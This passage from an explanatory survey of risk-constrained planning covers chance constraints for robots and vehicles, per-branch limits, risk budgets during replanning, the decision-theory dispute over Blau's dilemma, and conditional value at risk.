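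Even the linear program is impractical for the submersible. The vehicle's best next action can depend on every sample it has taken, so each history counts as a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Solving the program also means first calculating the risk and reward of every state, and each calculation requires updating the vehicle's map.

### A limit that rises with the reward

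Ayton and Williams also question whether the limit should be a single number. With a low limit, the submersible stays away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples lie beside them, while a high limit results in it going close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. They let the user specify a function Δ(x), the highest acceptable probability of failure for a plan with an expected reward of x. The function must never decrease, and it must be concave, so that each additional unit of reward permits no more additional risk than the one before.

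In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 5, 6 and 10 and risks of 1%, 2% and 5%. If the permitted risk is 0.4% per unit of reward, the limits are 2%, 2.4% and 4%. The action with a reward of 10 exceeds its limit, so the best permitted action is the one with a reward of 6. No penalty for failure would lead to this choice, because the action with a reward of 10 is best when the penalty is below 125 and the action with a reward of 5 is best when it is above 125.

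A limit that rises with reward does not fully solve the problem that Ayton and Williams describe. In the earlier example, plan B earned only 0.01 more than plan A at eight times the risk. A limit of 0.1% per unit of reward would still allow both plans, so the planner would still choose B. The function ties the permitted risk to a plan's total reward, but the operator objects to the risk taken for the last small part of that reward.

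### Testing each history separately

Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, replaces the limit on the whole policy with a test that it can apply to one history at a time. For a history in which the vehicle stays safe throughout, let S be the product of 1 − r over all its actions, where r is the risk of each action. The history passes if

$$\frac{1 - S}{S} \le \Delta(f(h)),$$

where f(h) is the sum of the expected rewards of the actions taken. Using expected rewards prevents a single unlucky sample from ruling out an otherwise good plan.

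Ayton and Williams prove that a policy meets the limit if every safe history it can produce passes this test. They give histories that end in a collision a value of zero. Dividing by S compensates for this, so the average value over all histories is exactly the execution risk. In the Europa example, the vehicle skirts the vent safely after a rich sample with probability 0.5 × 0.984. This history has a value of 0.016/0.984, so it contributes 0.8%. Staying clear after a poor sample contributes 0.1%, for the same total of 0.9% as before. If every history is within its own limit, the execution risk is at most the average of those limits. Because Δ is concave, that average is no higher than the limit for the plan's average reward.

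The test is stricter than necessary. With a constant limit, it prevents the vehicle from moving risk between branches. Skirting the vent after a rich sample has a value of 1.63%, which fails a limit of 1%, so Vulcan would stay clear in both cases and earn 7 instead of 13. With a limit of 0.1% per unit of reward, entering the vent after a rich sample has a value of 2.56% and a limit of 3%, so the vehicle may enter, but it has to stay clear after a poor sample. This plan earns 18, the most that any deterministic policy with an open-water start could earn under that limit.

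Since each history has its own test, Vulcan can use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The planner samples possible missions from start to finish instead of examining them all. At each point it tries the action with the highest value of

$$\tilde{Q}(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_h}{N_{h,a}}},$$

where Q̃ is the average reward found so far, N_h counts the samples that passed through this point, N_{h,a} counts those that took action a, and c is a constant. The square root gives rarely tried actions another chance. If a sampled history fails the test, the planner deletes its last action, and if a point has no actions left, it also deletes the action that led there. When the time runs out, it checks the outcomes of its chosen policy that it never sampled.

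### Speed and lost reward

Ayton and Williams first tested Vulcan on a gambling game. A player chooses among three machines with uncertain payouts. Each machine has a 0.05% to 0.15% chance of breaking down on every play, and a breakdown ends the game. The player can also stop at any time for a small, certain reward.

With a limit of 0.2% per unit of reward, an exhaustive version of Vulcan earned between 2.2% and 3.3% less reward than the best deterministic policy in games of three to eight plays. Across different limits in games of four plays, the loss averaged 4.45% among the cases with any loss and sometimes exceeded 6%. With six plays, the exhaustive version was 600 times faster than a mixed-integer program that also treated each history as a separate state, and over 50 times faster than a linear program that merged identical states and allowed random choices.

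With nine plays, the exhaustive version took 18 minutes, while none of the linear or integer programs finished in two hours. The sampling version took one minute and came within 0.08% of the exhaustive version's reward.

RAO\* was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven plays, but slower in longer games. With ten plays and a constant limit of 1.25%, RAO\* took 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan needed 310 seconds to return a complete policy in every run, with an average loss of 1.2%.

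This game gave RAO\* little to prune. Ten plays on the riskiest machine have a total risk of 1.49%, only slightly above the limit, and ten plays on either of the others stay below 1%. Because the player can always stop safely, the planner also can't assume any risk beyond the next play. RAO\* would be better suited to a mission with many routes that clearly exceed the limit. The weak limit also helps explain Vulcan's small loss of reward, since there was little to gain from moving risk between branches. In the Europa example with a constant limit, the same method loses 46% of the reward.

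The largest test resembled the Europa mission. A vehicle made nine moves on a grid with obstacles, which gives 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible histories. In three minutes, Vulcan found a policy that sent the vehicle through a narrow gap between two obstacles only if its samples had been good enough. The best possible reward for this problem is unknown, so no one can say how far the policy falls short of it. Vulcan's guarantee covers only the outcomes it has explored, and Ayton and Williams do not say whether the policy was complete after three minutes.

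In one of the published outcomes, the vehicle was allowed through the gap because it had measured high values earlier in the mission, although it did not find high values there. Past success is an odd reason to accept a higher risk of losing the vehicle. Data already sent home are safe whatever the vehicle does next, but a collision would destroy any data still on board, which is a reason for more caution.

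### Learned estimates and shortest paths

Several later planners learn estimates that people would otherwise have to supply. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies* (2020) combines tree search with a learned predictor and solves a linear program on a small sampled part of the tree. It handled problems with about a million states, but the predictor removes the formal guarantee. In *ConstrainedZero* (2024), Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the value of a belief, the best action and the probability of failure, which avoids long simulations during planning. Zhitnikov and Indelman's *Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) addresses continuous states and observations. It constrains a quantity calculated from the agent's belief and lets the user set the confidence with which the constraint must hold.

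*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, August 2026) applies Dijkstra's algorithm to robots that may slip sideways. The algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost route through a map, but it assumes that every move goes as intended. Arief and colleagues replace the cost of each move with its expected total cost, including everything that follows, minus the remaining cost from the place where the robot meant to arrive. If none of these differences is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best policy for the problem with slips. In their tests, this condition held for slip probabilities of up to 30%. One search backward from the goal gives an action for every location, so a robot that slips can carry on without planning again.

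Their planner learns the travel costs from experience and can also limit the probability of contact with moving obstacles. The probability of a trip without contact is a product of the probabilities for each step, while Dijkstra's algorithm adds costs. The planner therefore uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, and adds

$$-\lambda \ln(1 - \hat{p})$$

to the cost of each move, where p̂ is the estimated probability of contact. After each trip it adjusts the penalty λ, raising it if there was a contact and lowering it slightly if there wasn't.

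On benchmarks for grid navigation, drilling and drone surveillance, the planner matched a standard method that knew the true slip probabilities, while using 4.5 to 19.3 times less computation. During learning, it had one seventeenth as many contacts as a planner that assumed no slips and replanned after each slip. The contact rate stayed within limits that spanned two orders of magnitude. But the limit applies to the average over many trips, so the policy for a single trip can exceed it if the policies for other trips are safer.

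## A rover facing two tunnels: a limit kept on average and broken in some branches

In the Europa example, the submersible could run a 1.6% risk after a rich sample because its risk after a poor one was low enough to keep the average within the 1% limit. The same averaging can produce a plan that few operators would accept. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost of the trip may not exceed 5. Before the rover enters A, it gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time.

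Half of the readings are warnings. After a warning, A is rocky with probability 0.8, so entering it has an expected cost of 8. After a clear reading, the expected cost is 2. The average is 5, so entering A regardless of the reading meets the limit and earns a reward of 12. In Ho and colleagues' simplified numerical version, the rover can instead take B at the start, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 5. The optimal plan is therefore to enter A, even after a warning.

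These are limits on expected cost, but the example also works with probabilities of failure. Suppose rocks wreck the rover in 2% of crossings and the operator accepts a 1% risk of losing it.

| Situation | Expected cost of entering A | Risk of losing the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 5 | 1% |
| After a warning | 8 | 1.6% |
| After a clear reading | 2 | 0.4% |

The execution risk, meaning the risk from the current point onward, is 1% at the start. It rises to 1.6% after a warning, but the rover still enters the tunnel.

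### Bellman's principle of optimality

In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it can reach. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. If V\*(x) is the highest expected reward from state x onward, then

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \bigl\{ r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(x')] \bigr\},$$

where r(x, a) is the immediate reward for action a and x′ is the next state. A planner can therefore solve the last step first and work backward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, names the crucial assumption: the future depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

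This assumption fails when the limit applies to the whole mission. Whether the rover may enter A after a warning depends on what it would do after a clear reading, just as the submersible's options after a rich sample depended on its plan for a poor one. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) makes the same point about joint chance constraints, which depend on the entire path. It adds a variable to the state, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP that dynamic programming can solve.

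Haviv (1996), in *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the only optimal policy of a constrained MDP can violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, go through his example. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over all possible runs. With probability 0.5 it enters a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y with two options. One is worth \$10 per step, and the other is worth \$20 per step but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time. The \$20 option would bring the average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the planner must choose the \$10 option. But if the system had started at y, the \$20 option would have met the limit.

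Here the limit makes the planner too careful, rather than too bold as in the cave, because it counts the risk from a region the system can no longer enter once it is at y. Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. The original policy remains optimal at y if the limit there is 5%, which is what remains after accounting for the other region. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, since it seems wrong for a decision to depend on events that can no longer happen.

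They also prove that, when a suitable penalty enforces the limit from the start, the original policy still satisfies Bellman's equation with the same penalty at every state it can reach. A planner can therefore replan without contradicting itself if it keeps the penalty, but may not be able to if it keeps the original limit instead. In the cave, the implied penalty is zero because the plan with the highest reward has an expected cost of exactly 5. A planner with no limit would also send the rover into A.

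### Stochastic self-destruction

Ho and colleagues call the rover's behavior stochastic self-destruction. In half of all runs, the rover exceeds the limit to earn more, even though it could still stay within the limit by turning to B. They attribute this to how the problem is stated, not to the algorithms that solve it. Forbidding random choices does not prevent it, because the plan for the cave contains none.

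The effect can be much larger than in the cave. If a plan reaches one branch with probability p and the average risk on the others is q, the risk on that branch can be as high as (Δ − (1 − p)q)/p, where Δ is the limit. With a limit of 1%, a branch that occurs in 5% of runs can have a risk of 16.2% if the average risk elsewhere is 0.2%. If a branch occurs in fewer than 1% of runs and the others have no risk, the plan can meet the same limit even if the rover is certain to be lost on that branch.

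Whether this is a fault depends on what the user meant by the limit. If an agency sends out a thousand rovers and accepts losing ten on average, the plan meets its limit and earns the highest reward possible within it. But an operator who has only one rover and has just read the warning has little reason to care how safe the trip would have been after a different reading.

If the rover replans after a warning with the same limit of 5, it is no longer allowed to enter A and turns to B, which by then earns much less than it would have at the start. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the average reward was 12.00 without replanning and 6.12 with it. The lower figure is about what the rover would average if it earned 12 after a clear reading and nothing after a warning. Taking B at the start would have earned 10. The rover does worse than if it had stuck to either plan because it approaches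 A planning to enter, then changes its plan after a warning.

Economists and control theorists call this problem time inconsistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given everything that has happened so far.

### A limit at every reachable belief

To remedy this, Haviv applied the constraint to each path the system might take instead of to the average. This is too strict for a chance constraint, because a violation either happens or doesn't on any single path, so any limit below 100% would forbid violations entirely. Ho and colleagues propose an intermediate approach, the recursively constrained POMDP, which applies the limit to the agent's expected cost at every belief it can reach.

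The planner keeps a remaining limit d for each history h of actions and observations. It starts at the user's limit ĉ, and after each action the planner subtracts that action's expected cost:

$$d(h_0) = \hat{c}, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Here C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of action aₜ under the belief bₜ, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count less. The division has no effect when γ = 1. A policy is admissible only if its expected future cost is at most d(hₜ) after every history that can occur.

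If the limit is 5 and the next action has an expected cost of 1, the remaining limit is 4 on every branch that follows. Any part of the limit left unused on a safe branch can't be added to the limit on a dangerous one. In the cave, approaching A has a cost of 0, so the remaining limit is still 5 after a warning. The rover can't enter A then, because that would have a cost of 8. Its best plan is therefore to take B at the start, for a reward of 10.

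The remaining limit also restores Bellman's principle. If the planner treats the belief and the remaining limit together as the state, it can again solve each situation separately, regardless of what happened earlier.

Ho and colleagues prove that if any admissible policy exists, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Suppose an optimal policy chooses at random between two actions after some history. The two actions lead to different later histories, each of which must meet its own limit. A safe action can't make up for a dangerous one, so both must be admissible on their own. The planner can therefore always choose the better of the two, which earns at least as much as the mixture. Repeating this for every random choice gives a deterministic policy. If the limit applies only at the start, a random choice can earn more than any deterministic policy, as it did for the driver with two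 paths.

Their planner, ARCS, first finds a policy with a very low expected cost. It then searches a tree of histories for higher rewards, using the low-cost policy wherever the tree ends. The table compares it with CGCP, a planner that applies the limit only at the start. ARCS had no violations, which are runs in which the remaining limit d falls below zero.

| Problem | CGCP: reward | CGCP: violations | CGCP with replanning: reward | CGCP with replanning: violations | ARCS: reward |
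|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind a door | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 78% | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 |

The violation rates measure how often CGCP's plans relied on averaging to meet the limit. CGCP still kept its average costs at or below that limit, apart from small excesses that could be due to chance. In the problem with three tunnels, it entered the most rewarding one 51% of the time even after observing rocks there.

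The new rule lowered the reward by 17% in the cave and by 36% to 39% in three of the other problems. Part of this loss comes from slow computation. When Ho and colleagues raised the cost limit to 1,000, too high to matter, ARCS earned only 14.9 with seven rocks, while an ordinary POMDP planner earned 23.9 in the same five minutes. With four rocks and with three tunnels, ARCS matched the ordinary planner in this test, so the losses of 38% and 36% there probably come from the rule itself. In the Europa example with a 1% limit, the rule would cut the reward from 13 to 7, as Vulcan's test of each history did.

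Oddly, the rule also makes the rover's best permitted plan worse when the rover has a sensor. Without one, the rover could enter A at an expected cost of 5 and earn 12.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) limit the expected future cost after every reachable history. The limit depends only on the current state, not on past costs, as if the mission were starting there. For example, a robot that comes close to people would have to meet the limit for that place however safe its trip had been so far.

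Even under this rule, the best action can depend on the past. In their example, a system starts in state 1, where the limit is 0, or in state 2, where it is 1. Both lead to state 3, where an action with a reward of 1 also has a cost of 1. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take this action, because that would break the limit for runs that began in state 1. If the policy also uses the starting state, it can take the action in runs that began in state 2.

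Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy that ignores history is NP-hard. The problem is easier when the policy can use history. For each state, their algorithm approximates the combinations of reward and cost that a permitted policy can achieve. It picks one combination as a target and updates the target after every step, which avoids listing the exponentially many histories. It runs in polynomial time and comes within a chosen error of the best reward and of every limit.

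### A fresh limit at every replanning

A real vehicle often plans only a few seconds ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. If each new plan gets the full risk limit, the limit no longer holds for the mission as a whole. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a racetrack with two sharp curves. Taking the first at 100 mph and taking the second at 90 mph each carry a 10% risk of a crash, and taking either at 70 mph is safe. The limit for both curves together is 10%.

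The best plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70. But if the car gets through the first curve and the planner replans with a new 10% limit, it chooses 90 for the second. Each plan stays within the limit, but the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% because the planner never carries out the cautious second half of its first plan.

With a limit of 1%, a planner that takes the full 1% risk before each replanning has a total risk of 10% after 10 plans, 40% after 50 and 95% after 300. The total can still exceed the limit if each plan gets only its proportional share. Suppose a mission has 100 steps and a limit of 1%, and each plan looks 10 steps ahead with a limit of 0.1%. If the planner replans after every step, it may put the entire 0.1% into the first step each time, which adds up to as much as 10% over the mission.

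Gan and Mandal's rule avoids this, although it also treats every point as a new start. It applies to one policy for the whole mission, and that policy must meet the limit at the beginning too. Leaving discounting aside, taking both curves fast has a 19% risk from the start, so a 10% limit rules it out.

A limit on each plan can still make a robot safer. In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, Suganda and Hu (2026) use such a limit to decide when a robot among moving obstacles should replan. The robot compares its recent forecasts with what the obstacles did, and widens its safety margins when the forecasts were poor. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability that its current plan will violate a margin by more than a set amount. If this bound exceeds the limit, the robot looks for another route or speed.

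In simulations where the forecast errors changed along the way, this method had 83% fewer collisions than a safety filter that checked only the next action. In a crowd of 30 obstacles with steadier errors, the benefit was small, with 3 collisions in 100 trips compared with 4 for the filter. The robot replanned about 35 times per trip in the crowd, and Suganda and Hu say their guarantee covers one fixed plan under the information available at the time, not the whole trip.

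### Keeping a risk budget

To limit the risk of a whole drive, Huang and colleagues introduce the interval risk bound:

$$\Pr(\text{collision within } T \text{ steps}) \le \rho_0 + \delta T.$$

The fixed part ρ₀ suits a single task, such as a turn, while the rate δ suits a vehicle that operates indefinitely and would eventually use up any fixed limit. If ρ₀ is 0.001% and δ is one in a million per step, the bound is about 0.1% after 1,000 steps.

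Their planner keeps a risk budget, which starts at ρ₀. It works as follows:

1. Look for the best plan whose risk, added up over all its steps, fits within the budget. For every step, the planner counts the probability of a collision at that step and the probability of a collision during an emergency stop from there.
2. If there is such a plan, carry out its first action and subtract that action's risk, including the risk of the emergency stop, from the budget.
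3. If there isn't, make an emergency stop and wait until a plan fits. (A vehicle that has stopped counts as safe, even if another hits it.)
4. Add δ to the budget and return to step 1.

On the racetrack, the first curve uses the whole 10%, and the car has to take the second at 70.

Huang and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated trailer yard, where the vehicle met another vehicle turning left. They set the limit at 1% and ran each method 1,000 times.

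| Method | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replanning with a fresh limit | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replanning with optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The fresh limit did no harm here because the drive had only one risky moment. It was the safest method because its forecasts ignored what the vehicle would observe later, which made it too cautious. Compared with the fresh limit, the risk budget lowered the cost by only 0.6% and led to ten times as many collisions.

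A second simulation had two other vehicles and a limit of one in a million, which corresponds to roughly one collision per year of operation. Planning with a risk budget had a 9.6% lower cost than replanning with a fresh limit. There were no collisions in 1,000 runs, but that is far too few runs to test such a low limit. The team then ran the planner on a real 12-ton truck turning into an aisle among simulated vehicles, and the truck stayed within its risk budget.

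The rate δ needs care because the budget grows even while the vehicle is standing still, and unused risk carries over. At one in a million per step, a vehicle that waits for 10,000 steps can then take a 1% risk on a single maneuver. The truck replanned 20 times a second, so if each replanning counts as a step, the bound rises by 7.2 percentage points per hour.

### Risk that did no harm

Suppose two drivers got through the first curve, one at 100 mph and the other at 70. They now face the same second curve, but a 10% limit on the probability of crashing anywhere on the track allows only the slower driver to take it at 90. This looks unfair to the faster driver. Chong and colleagues' objection applies, since a crash at the first curve can no longer happen.

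But if surviving a risk restored the allowance, the total risk would again be 19%. The 10% limit covers everyone who sets out, including those who crash at the first curve, but only the survivors would have their allowance restored. A limit for the whole mission therefore has to count every risk taken, whether or not it did harm.

A small refund is consistent with the limit. After a step with risk r, the mission stays within Δ if the risk of the rest is at most

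$$\frac{\Delta - r}{1 - r},$$

because only a fraction 1 − r of runs get that far. With a limit of 10% and a first step of 4%, the remainder is 6.25% instead of 6%. Huang and colleagues' planner subtracts the full amount, so it is slightly stricter than it needs to be.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, replan without keeping a running total. At each step, their planner calculates the probability of finishing safely if the vehicle continues with the old plan. A new plan's probability must be at least a fixed fraction γₖ of that, where γₖ can be 1. The old plan always passes this test, so the planner always has a plan it can use. The probability of a safe mission is at least that of the first plan multiplied by all the fractions. If the first plan is 99.5% safe and the limit is 1%, the product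 of the fractions must be at least 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. On the racetrack, the old plan takes the second curve at 70 with no risk. With a fraction of 1, the new plan must also be free of risk, so the car can't speed up.

This rule keeps the limit for the mission as a whole, but not on every branch. Wang and Gros point out that a run of bad luck can leave a vehicle with a lower chance of finishing safely than the user specified at the start. In the cave, their test would let the rover continue into A after a warning, because that was the old plan, while the method of Ho and colleagues would forbid it.

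With a fixed penalty for a crash, the planner doesn't need to track past risk. It weighs the time saved at the second curve against the danger there and makes the same choice for both drivers. But if it chooses to go fast at both curves, the total risk is 19%, and no limit prevents this.

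## A planner offered free information: objections from decision theory

When the limit applied after every sensor reading, the rover in the cave would have earned more without its sensor. Decision theorists had noticed this kind of loss almost fifty years earlier, and it started a long dispute about chance constraints.

*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) defines the expected value of perfect information as the average gain in profit from knowing at planning time how uncertain events will turn out. No survey or forecast can be worth more than this. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave a chance-constrained example in which this value was negative, which should never happen because a planner can ignore what it learns. Sample information, which reveals only part of the truth, was also harmful in the example, though its value was less negative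 than that of perfect information.

### A forecast that lowers the reward

Suppose a planner can choose between a risky plan with a reward of 10 and a safe plan with a reward of 1. The risky plan violates the safety condition only in a bad state of the world, which has a probability of 10%. The risk limit is also 10%, so the planner takes the risky plan and earns 10.

Now the planner gets a free, perfect forecast, and the limit applies again once the planner knows the state. In the good state, the risky plan has no risk and earns 10. In the bad state, the risky plan is certain to violate the condition, so the planner must take the safe plan, which earns 1. The average reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, which is 0.9 less than without the forecast, although the planner no longer violates the condition.

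A partial forecast might detect half of the bad states and never give a false alarm. If there is no warning, the probability of a bad state is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and the planner can take the risky plan.

| Forecast | Limit applies | Average reward | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | once | 10 | 10% |
| Partial | after each report | 9.55 | 5% |
| Perfect | after each report | 9.1 | 0% |
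| Perfect | on average over reports | 10 | 10% |

The first three rows follow Blau's pattern, but a poor forecast can do more harm than a perfect one. If the forecast is right only 51% of the time in either state, it gives a warning in 49% of cases. Each warning raises the probability of a bad state only from 10% to 10.4%, but that is over the limit. So the planner takes the safe plan almost half the time, and its average reward falls to 5.57.

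The loss is this large because the risky plan's probability of violation was already equal to the limit. If the limit were 5%, a planner with no forecast would have to take the safe plan, and a perfect forecast would raise its reward from 1 to 9.1.

If the limit applies to the probability of a violation averaged over all reports, information can't hurt, because the planner is still allowed to do whatever it would have done without the report. In the example, the planner takes the risky plan even after learning that this will violate the condition, much as the rover entered the tunnel after a warning.

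Neither an inviolable constraint nor a penalty causes this problem. Under an inviolable constraint, a plan that has no risk before the forecast has no risk after any report, so the planner never loses an option. With a penalty of 50 for a violation, the risky plan is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 without a forecast, and a perfect forecast raises the planner's average to 9.1. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in general for a single rational decision maker. As *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes his result, garbling a report before the decision maker reads it can never increase their highest achievable expected utility.

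### Charnes and Cooper's defense

Charnes and Cooper, who had helped introduce chance constraints, disputed Blau's dilemma in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). Hogan, Morris and Thompson then criticized chance constraints more broadly in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a shortfall afterward at a known cost and includes the expected cost of that correction in the objective.

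Hogan and colleagues built on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. For example, suppose a gallon of heating oil costs a company \$1 to make in advance and \$20 to buy in an emergency. An additional gallon made in advance is worth its cost as long as the probability of needing it is above 1/20. A planner using a recourse model therefore makes enough oil to lower the probability of a shortage to 5%, and so does a planner with a 5% limit. But if the emergency price doubles, the planner using the recourse model lowers the probability to 2.5%, while the planner with the limit keeps to 5% until someone changes it. To change the limit correctly, that person needs to know the emergency price, and could then use the recourse model directly.

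Hogan and colleagues also found little evidence in published applications that people used chance constraints with the necessary care. They concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value for computation.

Charnes and Cooper (1983), in their *Response*, objected that Hogan and colleagues had based a general indictment on a very simple, artificial example and analyzed that example incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* that this issue was tangential and did not change their conclusions.

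Even if one example were wrong, the oil problem would still count against a fixed limit, because the right probability there depends on a price that the limit leaves out. Hogan and colleagues' argument is therefore strong wherever such a price exists, but weaker for the original problem at Standard Oil, where relieving a shortage took extraordinary measures outside the company's control. Careless applications are also a weak argument against the method, since people can misuse a recourse model too.

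Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) used a utility function to work out what a sample is worth to a planner with a chance constraint, and in this version information never had negative value. LaValle (1987) argued that the utility function had turned the problem into a different one, so the result did not refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* gave a counterexample to one step of LaValle's argument. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

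Despite the flaw in that step, LaValle's conclusion holds for a limit that applies after each report. Free information never makes a planner that maximizes expected utility worse off. It does make the planner in the example worse off, so no utility function can reproduce that planner's choices.

### The axioms that a limit breaks

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a decision maker whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. The axioms are completeness (the decision maker can compare any two options), transitivity (the preferences never go in a circle), independence, and continuity. A planner with a fixed risk limit satisfies transitivity but can violate the other three.

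Independence means that if B is better than A, a coin flip between B and some third plan is better than a coin flip between A and that same plan. Suppose A has a reward of 10 and a risk of 20%, while B has a reward of 1 and no risk. With a limit of 10%, the planner prefers B. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the planner carries out its chosen plan (heads) or a safe plan with a reward of 1 (tails). Choosing A now gives a total risk of 10% and an average reward of 5.5, so the planner prefers A, which violates independence. But once the coin has landed heads, the planner would prefer B again.

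Continuity means that a sufficiently small chance of something worse can't reverse a clear preference. A limit on risk can violate this condition. Suppose the limit is 10% and the planner can earn 10 or 5, each at a risk of exactly 10%. It takes the 10. If that option also came with a one-in-a-million chance of switching to a plan with a 50% risk, its total risk would be 10.00004%, and the planner would have to take the 5 instead.

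As for completeness, a limit alone provides no way to compare two plans that both exceed it.

A planner that subtracts a penalty for violations from its reward satisfies all four axioms, because the expected reward minus the expected penalty is an expected utility. A planner that gives safety lexicographic priority over reward violates only continuity, because it accepts any loss of reward for the slightest reduction in risk. It can still decide what to do after heads without considering what would have happened after tails.

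### Duties and values without a price

Defenders of a limit can reply that it isn't meant to describe what the operator wants. It may come from a regulation or a duty to other people, or it may stand in for something nobody can price, such as the lives at risk in Geibel and Wysotzki's chemical plant.

On this view, the forecast in the example is not paradoxical. It lowers the reward by 0.9 and the probability of a violation by 10 percentage points, or 9 units of reward for each violation avoided. If a violation injures a bystander, the operator bears this loss while the bystander benefits, and the value of the information is negative only because the calculation leaves out the bystander's benefit.

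But this reply doesn't remove the operator's reason to avoid the forecast. An operator that must keep the risk below 10% given what it knows can earn more by avoiding information, for instance by leaving a sensor off the vehicle. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require the sensor as well as the limit. Applying the limit to the average risk over all reports would remove the incentive, but it would also allow the operator to go ahead when it knows someone will be hurt.

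### One centimeter or ten meters

A chance constraint also does not account for how bad a violation is. Suppose two plans each keep a vehicle out of a forbidden zone 99% of the time, but the vehicle enters the zone by 1 centimeter when the first plan fails and by 10 meters when the second fails. Both plans meet a 1% limit, so a planner with that limit will choose the second if it saves even a little fuel.

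Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the violation into account. It is the average loss in the worst cases, where the user chooses the share α of cases to count as the worst. For a loss Z,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\tau}\left\{\tau + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-\tau,\,0)]\right\}.$$

Here Z is how far the vehicle enters the zone, or zero if it stays out. The worst 5% of cases are the 1% in which the vehicle enters and another 4% in which it doesn't. For the second plan, the average over these cases is (1% × 10 m + 4% × 0)/5%, or 2 meters.

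| Measure | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering | 1% | 1% |
| Average over all cases | 0.01 cm | 10 cm |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.2 cm | 2 m |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 cm | 10 m |

If the user allows an average of 5 centimeters in the worst 5% of cases, the first plan is acceptable and the second is not.

An older measure, value at risk (VaR), is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. A chance constraint is a limit on VaR, because the probability of a positive loss is at most α exactly when VaR is zero or less. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example in which minimizing VaR leads to a bad choice. One plan has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 30%, VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the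 second, so a robot that minimizes VaR chooses the second plan, despite its 20% chance of a ten billion loss. CVaR is about 2.67 for the first plan and 6.7 billion for the second.

### Coherent risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone ask what properties a sensible measure of risk should have. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The measure of risk determines the size of the deposit. A measure is coherent, a term from finance, if it satisfies four axioms:

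- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- A certain additional cost of \$100 raises the deposit by \$100.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- The deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR violates the last axiom. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 4% chance of causing \$100 of damage. At α = 5%, the VaR of each robot is zero, so neither owner has to deposit anything. But the chance that at least one robot causes damage is 7.84%, so the deposit for the pair is \$100. With CVaR, the deposit is \$80 for each robot and about \$103 for the pair.

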